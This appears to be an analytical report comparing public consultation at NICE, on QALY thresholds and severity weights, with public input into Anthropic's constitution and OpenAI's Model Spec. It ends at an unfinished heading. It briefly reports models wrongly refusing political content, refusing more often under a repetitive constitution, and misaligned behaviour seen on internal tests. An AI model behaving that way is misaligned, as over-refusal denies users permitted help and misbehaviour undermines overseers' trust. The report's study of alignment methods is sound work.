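People can compromise more easily when choosing several items from a list than when making a yes-or-no decision. Each participant in Quebec chose five of 37 indicators, so a professional could vote for prompt appointments and still have four votes left. A committee deciding whether to fund a drug has less room to compromise, though it can limit which patients get the drug.

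Experts had also approved every indicator on the Quebec menu in advance, so a professional who switched to one that patients preferred was replacing one sensible aim with another. A funding committee that sides with patients, by contrast, may have to approve a drug it considers poor value.

The indicators had no cost-effectiveness ratios either. Working on one indicator uses staff time that could go to another, but nobody had to quantify this tradeoff. Dakin and colleagues found that the ratio alone predicts most decisions at NICE. That leaves less for patients to influence there.

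Patients also knew more about the question asked in Quebec, because they know from experience whether it is hard to get an appointment, but not how many months a drug delays a disease on average.

For these reasons, the Quebec result probably overstates how often patients would change a funding decision, though perhaps by less when a drug's cost-effectiveness ratio is close to the threshold. It is a better guide to decisions about what to measure or which of several acceptable aims to put first. Only a separate trial could show whether it applies to an AI developer's choices.

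## Whether public views changed the value rules that committees apply

A committee that judges individual drugs also needs general rules, such as how much the NHS should pay for a QALY and whether a QALY counts for more when the patient is very ill. These rules are the closest thing in health to an AI developer's behaviour specification. NICE has asked members of the public about its rules since 2002. Their views helped to shape its early principles and later gave it a reason to favour treatments for severe illness. But when NICE changed its rules to let the NHS pay more, the pressure usually came from ministers or from protests over particular drugs.

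### Thirty members of the public

In 2002, NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 people who largely reflected the make-up of the UK population. David Haslam, then NICE's chair, wrote in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (2016) that its role was to give a public perspective on moral questions that affect NICE's guidance. Michael Rawlins, an earlier chairman, had written that NICE needed the council because, although NICE and its advisers were qualified to judge the science, they had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on the NHS.

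NICE set the questions. Members met for two or three days, heard from experts, argued and voted. NICE published their report for comment and presented it to its Board, which could accept or reject the advice. The Board put the values it endorsed into a document called *Social Value Judgements*. The first edition, in 2005, had 13 principles, and committees could depart from them for good reasons. Under the second edition, in 2008, all guidance was meant to follow the principles.

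*NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019), a study of 32 policy documents and eight interviews, treats the years up to 2008 as the period when the public most influenced NICE's principles. But the Citizens Council was only one source of those principles. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) also lists government policy, research, public consultations and the experience of Board and committee members. Three of the four people who wrote it had worked for NICE or sat on its committees, but they do not say which principles came from the Council.

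The ethnographic study *Citizens at the Centre* (2006) covered the Council's first four meetings. Its concluding chapter, *Reframing citizen deliberation*, reports that NICE was unsure at first what to do with the Council's reports, but found ways to use them in developing its thinking and practice. The chapter adds that the reports would disappoint anyone hoping to find ordinary people's values set out and reconciled by careful reasoning. If so, NICE's staff had to do much of the work of turning the discussions into principles, which makes the public's influence on those principles even harder to measure.

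### A vote that NICE overruled

In 2006, NICE asked the Council about the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. The Council voted 21 to 6 for NICE to adopt such a rule. Most members accepted that the NHS couldn't save every life at any price, but thought that people in desperate and exceptional circumstances should sometimes get more help than a strict calculation would allow.

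NICE declined to adopt the rule the Council wanted. In the 2008 edition of *Social Value Judgements*, it cited the needs of the anonymous patients who would lose care as a result. Peter Littlejohns, NICE's clinical and public health director, told the press that committees could already make exceptions, according to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*. Both sides therefore wanted some exceptions, and they disagreed less than the vote suggests. However, NICE's present principles still exclude a rule of the kind the Council wanted.

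The newspaper's report appeared a week after NICE had provisionally rejected four kidney cancer drugs that extended life by five to six months. Patients and politicians protested, and in January 2009 NICE told its committees to consider giving extra weight to treatments that extend life for people close to death. The patients normally had to have less than 24 months to live, and the treatment had to add at least three months. NICE treated this as separate from the rule of rescue. Still, a campaign for identifiable cancer patients had won a formal exception within months, although NICE had not adopted a somewhat similar exception that its own panel had voted for earlier.

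Consultation changed one detail of these end-of-life rules. NICE at first required that no comparable treatment be available on the NHS. Respondents asked what would count as an alternative, and NICE dropped the condition. This made the exception a little easier to claim, but NICE had already decided to create it.

### What the Council said about severity

The Council discussed severity of illness at a meeting that began on 31 January 2008. NICE asked whether its committees should take severity into account and, if so, whether to take it "into consideration" alongside the other evidence or build it into the QALY calculation, so that a health gain for a very ill person would count for more. NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) records how the 26 members who attended changed their minds.

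At the start, 20 members wanted severity to count, three didn't and three were unsure. Only six would choose between changing the QALY and the looser approach, and they split evenly. After a NICE director explained the difference, five preferred to change the QALY and six preferred the looser approach. By the last morning, 24 members wanted severity to count and two didn't. None of the 24 wanted to change the QALY.

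Members gave several reasons for opposing extra weights for severity. QALYs already reflect severity to some extent, because the public gives very poor states of health low values. Extra weights would make the calculation harder for outsiders to follow. Members also disliked the idea of "a mathematical or other formulaic approach", which might be as rigid as the QALY. One member's experience had weakened their confidence in formulas. She used a wheelchair, and her answers to the EQ-5D questionnaire had produced a score below zero, meaning a life worse than being dead, yet the others could see that she was cheerful.

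This advice probably did not change what NICE did. The Council's briefing paper had told members that committees already considered severity, so the Council had voted for existing practice. Shah and colleagues later looked for appraisals in which a committee had explicitly given extra weight to QALYs for a severe illness that wasn't terminal, and found no clear case. The closest was the appraisal of a drug for severe asthma, in which the committee had looked for a small group of very ill patients for whom the drug was good value.

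### Fourteen years to a severity weight

NICE introduced a formal weight for severe illness in January 2022, almost 14 years after the Council's meeting. The "severity modifier" multiplies a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if the patients lose enough health to their condition. NICE measures the loss in two ways and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

| Weight | QALYs lost (absolute shortfall) | Share of remaining QALYs lost (proportional shortfall) |
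|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | At least 18 | At least 95% |

Suppose a disease leaves a 30-year-old with 20 QALYs instead of 40. She loses only half of her remaining health, but a loss of 20 QALYs is large enough for a weight of 1.7. An 80-year-old whose disease leaves him with 0.5 QALYs instead of 5 loses only 4.5, but that is 90% of what he had left, so the weight is 1.2. If a drug costs an extra £12,000 and adds 0.3 QALYs, it normally costs £40,000 per QALY. A weight of 1.2 lowers this to about £33,000, and a weight of 1.7 to about £23,500.

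The Council had asked for severity to count but had unanimously rejected this way of counting it. At most, it contributed to the direction of the change, and other influences may have done so too. NICE and the health department had paid for two research projects on the value of a QALY, both completed in 2008, which concluded that the public probably wanted some QALYs to count for more. The government that took office in 2010 also proposed giving more weight to severe illness when setting drug prices.

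NICE gave its own reasons in its 2021 *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes*. It had found good evidence that the public favours treating severe disease, but little evidence that the public favours extending life for people near death. The end-of-life rules, in force for 12 years, therefore lacked public support. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of the 2022 changes, agrees that the rules had failed to reflect public preferences and calls the severity modifier a partial remedy.

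But NICE could not determine from research how large the new weights should be. It took the extra weight that committees had been giving to end-of-life treatments and spread it over severe conditions generally, so that the total would stay about the same. Today's top weight for severity, 1.7, also came from the old rules and goes back to the dispute over cancer drugs. In 2009, a committee had considered sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug that cost about £50,000 per QALY. To bring that figure down to £30,000, the committee would have had to value the drug's benefits about 70% more highly than usual (50,000 / 30,000 = 1.67).

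NICE kept the total extra weight constant to avoid displacing more care. According to its *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), NICE also had little choice, because it needs the health department's agreement for any change of method that raises costs. Public preferences could therefore influence how NICE divided the extra weight among patients, but not the total.

NICE consulted twice on the new methods. Of the 196 organisations and individuals who answered the first consultation, 40% came from industry, 23% were patient organisations and 5% were individuals who weren't academics. Most respondents supported replacing the end-of-life rules with a severity weight, but their support reflects the views of companies and charities more than those of the public.

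### From a standing council to one-off dialogues

The Council had stopped meeting before NICE introduced the severity weight. It produced its last report, on the use of anonymised care records, in November 2015. NICE had said that the Council's 2014 report, on fairness and efficiency, would help it update *Social Value Judgements*. NICE published the replacement for that document in January 2020. Charlton counted 3,108 words in it, compared with 7,041 in the 2005 edition, and found that the share devoted to procedure had risen from 13% to 45%. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, had said in its comments on the draft that the Council seemed inactive and that useful material about values had disappeared.

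NICE now seeks the public's views on such questions through its NICE Listens programme, which recruits new people for each subject and hires an outside company to run the discussions. It has covered health inequalities (28 people, 2021), the environment (23 people, 2022) and how NICE should choose its topics (56 people, 2023). NICE says the 2023 discussions contributed to the framework it now uses to choose topics, but it doesn't say which choices changed as a result.

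In 2025, NICE returned to the subject of severity with a public dialogue, which it commissioned from The Social Agency, a research company. The company recruited 30 people, 23 of whom completed four workshops totalling ten hours between July and September. They questioned experts with different views, met two committee members and acted as a committee themselves.

Many participants accepted from the start that severe illness should count for more. They became more cautious when they learned that new treatments displace other care, and were surprised that NICE doesn't know which care. Many came to want NICE to use the severity weight rarely, for highly effective treatments. They preferred the weight to the old end-of-life rules, but were unhappy that it still went so often to drugs for incurable cancers, and they couldn't see why the weights were 1.2 and 1.7. They strongly supported extra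 weight for treatments that stop an illness becoming severe. They disagreed on whether the weights should be higher or lower.

By contrast, a 2024 OHE survey, *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, had found that people would start favouring patients at much lower levels of severity than NICE does, and would give them more weight at almost every level. NICE can therefore find public support for either a larger severity bonus or a more sparing one.

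Twenty of the 23 participants filled in a questionnaire at the end. Ten agreed that their input would make a difference to how NICE makes decisions about severity, seven were neutral, two disagreed and one didn't answer. One wrote, "I don't have great confidence that our views will ultimately have much influence." NICE replied publicly that it planned no immediate change to the severity weight and would use the findings to design a much larger study. In that study, a representative sample of the English public will make choices that show how much weight they give to severity. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), the main phase began in January 2026 and the final report is due by the end of 2027, nearly 20 years after the Council's vote.

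It was reasonable for NICE not to rewrite a national rule on the views of 23 people who had reached no consensus on the weights. But some of their concerns had been raised before. In 2008, the Council asked NICE to take more account of people with first-hand experience when it valued states of health, and 23 of the Council's 26 members said that the EQ-5D needed fixing. Several participants in 2025 again objected to relying on the general public's valuations. NICE promised to keep monitoring the debate. It is about to adopt a new set of values, drawn from thousands of members of the public, for a newer version of the questionnaire.

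Such valuations are the most direct way public views enter NICE's decisions, but the people who provide them have no say in how the NHS uses the results.

### Ministers take control of the threshold

On 1 December 2025, the government announced the £5,000 rise in NICE's usual range that took effect the following April. Eight days later, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) opened a five-week consultation on two changes to the law. One would let ministers set the threshold, and the other would remove NICE's duty to consult on procedural changes resulting from ministers' instructions.

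*Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), DHSC's consultation document, first asked whether ministers' power should be "limited to" the standard threshold, which left people who opposed any such power without an obvious answer. It did not ask whether £5,000 was the right amount, or directly ask whether ministers should have the power at all. DHSC received 203 replies.

| Proposal | Individuals who disagreed (of 47) | Professionals who disagreed (of 80) | Organisations that disagreed (of 76) | All who disagreed |
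|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the power to the standard threshold | 72% | 61% | 42% | 57% |
| Apply the power to all NICE guidance on spending | 77% | 68% | 22% | 53% |
| Remove the duty to consult on resulting changes | 72% | 76% | 79% | 76% |

The first row is almost impossible to interpret because respondents disagreed for opposite reasons. The government's response, DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), acknowledges that many of those who disagreed opposed the power altogether. Most businesses also disagreed, but many of them wanted ministers to have wider powers. The split is clearer in the second row, where 89% of businesses agreed and most individuals didn't. Some patient groups sided with business on this. Gene People (2026), a charity for people with genetic conditions, wanted the power to cover treatments for very rare diseases so that patients with those diseases wouldn't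 fall further behind, but it also stressed that NICE should remain independent.

Opposition to removing the duty to consult was broad and included 60 of the 76 organisations. The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the country, but DHSC didn't dispute what they thought. It concluded that none of their concerns should materially change the proposals. The new regulations came into force on 24 March 2026.

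DHSC argued that an elected government should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. If ministers had already decided on a figure, NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on it. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government, but nobody elected the Citizens Council or the 203 respondents. Ministers also left NICE in charge of its other methods and free to consult on how to carry out their instructions, as it had done in January.

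But the reasons for wanting the power had little to do with what the public thinks a year of health is worth. DHSC wanted the threshold to reflect "industrial policy objectives, economic growth and investment". *Changes to NICE Regulations* (2026), by the Socialist Health Association, a campaign group that opposed the change, linked it to lobbying by drug companies and trade talks with the Trump administration. Both accounts could be true, since a government may pay more for medicines to secure investment or better terms of trade. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026) reports NICE's estimate that the higher range could allow three to five more medicines a year. Some respondents feared that the population would lose health overall.

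Ministers could have found some public support in the severity dialogue, where a few participants suggested raising the standard threshold instead of using a special weight so often. That support would have been weak, because the organisers had explained the threshold only as background and participants in the same discussions had expressed strong worries about displaced care.

### Why some advice had more effect

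Public advice seems to have had more influence when following it cost the NHS little. NICE could adopt general principles in 2005 without committing to any particular purchase. In 2022 it could give extra weight to treatments for severe illness because it took that weight away from end-of-life treatments. NICE rejected a rule of rescue, which might have been expensive.

NICE sometimes asked the public about a costly change only after making it. In 2011, a committee provisionally rejected a drug for osteosarcoma, a rare childhood cancer, partly because the usual discount rate shrank benefits that would last for decades. After public criticism, NICE allowed a lower rate in special circumstances, the same exception that later mattered for Strimvelis. Several months later it consulted the Citizens Council, which gave qualified support but was reluctant to list the circumstances in which the lower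 rate should apply. The Council's support came too late to have caused the change, though it may have made the new rule more legitimate.

These are the best-known disputes and may give too gloomy a picture. The Council also reported on less controversial subjects, such as social care and paying people to improve their health, where NICE had less reason to resist. The protesters of 2008 and 2011, who were also members of the public, had far more effect than the panel NICE had chosen to represent the public, perhaps because they were asking for a specific drug and could embarrass the government if they didn't get it.

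It was also easy for NICE to accept the Council's advice without changing much. By 2008, the Council had considered age, social disadvantage and rescue, and each time it had concluded that NICE should make some allowance in some circumstances, which many different rules would satisfy. The preference study due in 2027 should produce numbers, which would make a gap between public views and NICE's rules easier to see, for example if people want a top weight of 2.5 and NICE keeps 1.7. But a higher weight would probably raise costs, so NICE would again need the health department's agreement.

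## Whether public input changed the documents that set AI behaviour

Public input has changed a few lines of the documents that tell AI models how to behave. Anthropic reported adding one principle to Claude's constitution, on disability rights, after consulting about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI reworded its rule on political content and made several other changes to its Model Spec after surveying about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The company refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, and it put off a decision on erotica.

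A rule has changed if it now calls for behaviour that the old text forbade or left out, and has only been clarified if the new wording makes plain what the company already meant. By that test, the disability principle was a change and the new wording on politics was a clarification.

### How votes became a constitution

Anthropic trained its early Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method based on a list of short principles called a constitution. The principles typically took the form "Choose the response that is more X". During training, a model judged which of two replies better fitted a principle. Anthropic used large numbers of these judgements to train Claude, so a different list would have changed which replies were rewarded.

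In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public what such a list should contain. Huang and colleagues told participants that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. People voted on short statements through a modified version of Polis, an online discussion tool, and could add their own statements after voting on 30. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

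To turn this input into something a model could learn from, the researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, which left 275 statements. Where possible, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

Next, they ranked the 275 by how widely the different opinion groups accepted them, and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They chose to match it because no cut-off was obviously correct and they thought the training was more likely to work if the two texts were similar in length. The public's constitution could therefore hold only as many ideas as the company's.

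Finally, the researchers merged statements that made the same point and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The merging may have affected the results. The researchers tried to include each of the public's ideas only once, however many people had suggested it, whereas Anthropic's text used the word "harmless" six times, which probably gave that idea extra weight in training.

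The researchers made all these choices themselves. To limit their own influence, they had two or three people do the splitting and merging independently and then settle their differences, and they changed participants' words as little as they could.

The researchers may have caused some of the roughly 50% overlap with Anthropic's text, since they based seven of their 21 starting statements on Anthropic's principles. They doubt this made much difference, because participants added so many more statements.

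Anthropic had borrowed from documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights for its text, while the public's ideas seemed to be mostly their own, apart from one that resembles Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The public's text stressed objectivity, access for disabled people and replies that are easy to understand. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour.

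### How the two models compared

The two models, identical except for their constitutions, were about equally capable.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

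The Elo scores are based on paired comparisons, in which paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. The 22-point gap on harmlessness was only just statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, it means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) = 0.53. The paper's abstract calls the two models equivalent on this measure, which is a slight exaggeration. The paper labels the score "harmfulness" in its table but "harmlessness" in its text, which treats a higher score as better.

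The clearest advantage of the public's constitution was on social bias. The BBQ test measures this with questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether a model relies on a stereotype. For example, a model might be given a description of an older and a younger person, then asked which one struggles with technology. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and religion, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

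A representative sample of Americans supplied the principles in the public's constitution, but the model trained on it answered opinion polls slightly less like Americans than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Both models were closest to liberals. Huang and colleagues think the public's model scored lower because it more often declined to give an opinion. That fits participants' request for an impartial model, since a model can't be impartial and also answer polls like a typical American.

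The same model was more willing to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. When they asked whether to legalise murder, it advised against it, and the other model again tended to avoid the subject.

These examples are weaker evidence than the test scores, because two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models. The two constitutions also differed in more than values. Anthropic's was repetitive and more negative, so a model trained on it may have refused more often for reasons that had little to do with either group's beliefs. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution.

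Still, the experiment shows that principles supplied by the public can noticeably change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. A company that ignores such principles therefore can't easily argue that using them would ruin its product.

### What reached the released Claude models

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added one principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. There is fairly good evidence that public input caused this change. Huang and colleagues had found that Anthropic's existing constitution promoted fair treatment but did not specifically address accessibility. Anthropic might have added such a principle eventually, though there is no sign of this in the constitution it was using.

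The change was also small. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, the company reported adopting one of nearly 50 new ideas. It did not report adopting participants' emphasis on objectivity, one of the biggest differences between the two texts. Anthropic may have adopted other ideas without saying where they came from, but in that case nobody outside the company can attribute them to the public.

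### Who shaped the constitution of January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it "a holistic document" covering the context in which Claude works and the kind of entity the company would like Claude to be. The public's influence is now harder to trace because the new document has no separate line on disability, or on any other topic, to compare with what participants wrote in 2023.

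Anthropic sought feedback on the new constitution from external experts and asked earlier versions of Claude for input, according to Enterprise AI World. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Neither source describes a vote or a survey of the public.

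Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) reported discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hoped the discussions "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests.

One conversation did lead to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character had stressed that people often behave better when they have a mentor to turn to under pressure. To test whether something similar would help a model, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know how much of the drop came from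 the reminder and how much from pausing to ask for it.

This is a good example of outsiders supplying an idea that engineers might have missed, as patients did with insulin glargine. The idea changed an experiment, but Anthropic has not said that it changed the constitution. It is also debatable whether this was lay participation. A rabbi or a philosopher is a lay person in training models, but Anthropic invited these people because they had thought professionally about what makes someone good, so they resemble the clinicians at a NICE meeting more than the patients.

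The choice of guests matters too. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reported an anthropologist's warning that such efforts can favour some traditions and distort others. Anthropic replies, in effect, that it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition and wants it to draw on religious, secular and political views with equal rigour. A representative sample would reduce favouritism, but its members would probably know less about how character forms.

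Anthropic has also consulted ordinary users. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how, in December 2025, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. One person credited Claude with helping to explain an illness that doctors had misdiagnosed for over nine years, and another had lost a job to an AI system.

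The interviews covered far more people than any other exercise of this kind, but Anthropic asked them about their lives rather than asking them to choose between rules. A developer can draw many different rules from a lawyer's worry that she is losing the ability to read contracts by herself. Claude could ask her to try first, warn her occasionally, or do as she asks. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that the company uses the team's findings in changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. It doesn't link the interviews to a particular rule, so no published change to the constitution has been attributed to them so far.

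### OpenAI's first attempts

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, announced in May 2023, offered ten grants of $100,000 each. OpenAI said the results would not bind the company, at least for the time being. The grants mainly produced methods for consulting the public, and OpenAI then set up a "collective alignment" team to continue the work. OpenAI published its first Model Spec only in 2024, so there is no earlier version to compare it with for signs of the grants' effects.

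In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people and that early findings had informed some changes to the Model Spec. It didn't identify the changes, so they could have altered the rules or only improved the wording.

The study that OpenAI published that August is far more informative, because the company described its procedure and explained what it had turned down.

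### Ranking answers instead of reading rules

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the researchers showed participants specific requests to a chatbot, because few people would read the whole Model Spec and comment on it carefully. The researchers chose requests where reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. Each request came with four possible answers: one from GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, and three that the researchers generated to represent different realistic opinions.

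Participants ranked the four answers and explained their rankings. They also scored criteria for judging a reply and wrote their own. Each person reviewed five to 20 requests. About a third of participants lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language.

OpenAI then needed to know how the same answers would rank under the Model Spec. The staff who wrote the Spec know what they meant, but they couldn't produce the hundreds of thousands of rankings needed for the next stage. OpenAI instead had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the answers by applying the Spec's text, and called this the Model Spec Ranker.

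Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is less impressive than it sounds if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, because random guessing would then score 50%. Four answers make six pairs, so an 80% score would mean that a participant and the ranker typically put about five of the six pairs in the same order.

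The ranker may also have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If, for example, the same model would have agreed with participants 75% of the time without the Spec, the Spec would account for only five of the 80 percentage points. OpenAI could test this by running the model without the Spec, but it reports no such comparison.

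People who prefer the same answer may also disagree about the rule behind it. Two people may both prefer a refusal to insult a politician, one because she dislikes insults and the other because he supports the politician. OpenAI collected written explanations partly to tell such cases apart.

### Two routes from a disagreement to a proposal

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the text. The first relied almost entirely on a reasoning model, which examined cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, read the explanations and proposed new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again using the new wording, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the new rankings closer to the participants'. One version processed large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and another processed one conversation at a time to find subtler problems. The two versions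 produced largely similar proposals.

In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported each suggestion, contradicted it or didn't address it.

The researcher noticed things the automated process missed. In one conversation, a user hinted at suicide, and the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on the hint. But a researcher can't read everything if the exercise grows from 1,000 people to a million.

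Both routes checked proposals using a model in place of the participants. In the automated route, a proposal could succeed because it steered the ranker well, even if people would have disliked the new rule when they read it. OpenAI admits that it never showed participants the final proposals, and that only asking them would have established what they thought of them. Participants had no second round like the one NICE holds on its draft guidance.

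The company also worked mainly with preferences that participants had in common, so requests from a minority were unlikely to become proposals, however well argued. This approach makes sense for a document that sets one default for everyone.

### What OpenAI's staff did with the proposals

Staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. They also considered dangers that didn't appear in any single conversation, such as mass manipulation.

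This last point is a serious argument against simply doing what participants wanted. Someone who ranks four replies to one user's request for help with a persuasive message doesn't see the many other messages that the same rule would permit, or the voters who would receive them. OpenAI notes, for example, that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. This kind of information can change people's minds, as it did in NICE's severity dialogue.

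But this is also a reason to give participants more information and ask them again. OpenAI's own staff weighed the public input in 2025, but the company accepts that better methods would give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

OpenAI acknowledged a further limit on public input. It sorted proposals into "clarifications", which fitted the Spec's existing principles, and changes to those principles. It was also less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority, especially the fixed rules at the top.

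OpenAI has good reasons to be careful with those rules, which include some of its protections against serious harm. But under the policy, the public has the best chance of changing defaults, many of which individual users can already change for themselves, and the least chance of changing rules that nobody outside the company can override.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both describe one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't.

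| Change that participants seemed to want | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | Result for the Model Spec | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content meant for a broad audience | Adopted | Clarified wording | OpenAI updated the Spec in September 2025 |
| More political content tailored to its audience | Refused | No change | OpenAI's usage rules bar individualised campaign messages |
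| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | No change | OpenAI announced the feature in October 2025 and shelved it in March 2026 |

The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. "General" could be read as meaning about politics in general, so a model might have refused to write a leaflet supporting a named candidate for mayor. The new text keeps the ban on manipulation but allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign.

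OpenAI treated this as a clarification, since the principle remained the same. It could still matter to users, because a model that had been refusing to write such leaflets might now write them. OpenAI didn't report how often its models had wrongly refused, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In its *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025, OpenAI also credits the collective alignment process with "several other improvements" to the "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together" sections of the Spec, but doesn't list them. Some could have been changes to rules, so public input may have changed more than the wording on politics.

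OpenAI deserves credit for publishing participants' answers, what it refused to change, and why. Participants in its study could at least look up the result, unlike the patient groups that got no feedback from NICE.

### What happened to the rejected requests

OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. Its usage policies still bar all users, including those who don't work for a campaign, from creating individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each message before sending it.

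This is the only one of the three known requests in which participants clearly wanted something that OpenAI opposed, and OpenAI refused. One case is too few to show how the company usually behaves. OpenAI may have been right to refuse, because the people most at risk from targeted messages are voters who took no part in the survey. Still, the participants had no way to challenge the refusal.

According to OwnYourAI, a large share of participants supported allowing erotica, which OpenAI had already intended to do. The company deferred the change because it needed more research and product work to release the feature responsibly.

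In October 2025, less than two months after OpenAI published the study, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He defended the decision after a public backlash (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The survey may have given the company some confidence, but little of the decision can be credited to the survey because OpenAI already favoured the plan.

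OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed this to opposition inside and around the company. TechSpot reported OpenAI's own explanation, that it wanted to concentrate on other products, and the two explanations may both be true.

Altman had said in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", Fortune reported. The survey was a rough attempt to measure part of that view. On erotica, participants' support had less influence than the objections of staff, advisers and investors, or than the company's other priorities. Direct pressure may have achieved more than consultation, as in NICE's dispute over cancer drugs.

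### Later versions of the Model Spec

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since September 2025. In October 2025, it extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging emotional reliance on a chatbot. In December, it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026, it clarified how models should treat false premises and added more guidance on relationships with teenagers. The release notes for these updates don't mention public input.

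The survey is only one possible influence on the October 2025 update, as there is no available record of how the section came about. That update seems the most closely related to the survey, because the researcher in the human-led process had noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI had other reasons to work on the problem, and mental health experts were already advising it on how its models should respond to people in distress.

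On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published its largest reorganisation of the Spec in this period. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, also mentions changes to some default behaviours and the removal of most detailed style guidance. It doesn't attribute any of these changes to public input.

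Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar philosophically and in practice. If so, the five values mostly reorganise what OpenAI already believed. Choosing them would still have been an obvious time to consult the public, because people can discuss whether "care" should be a core value without knowing how models work.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A single survey that produced a clarification and some unlisted improvements gives the public very little control. OpenAI described the survey at the time as the start of something larger, and it could be, but the September 2025 update is still the only one since the survey in whose release note OpenAI credits the public with a change.

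## How the way people are asked shapes the values recorded

The organiser of a public exercise chooses who takes part, which answers they can give and how to combine those answers. These choices can determine which view prevails on contested questions, sometimes without the organiser noticing. They rarely determine the whole result, because people agree about much of what they want from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such choices in the exercises that informed their documents.

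### Who gives the ratings

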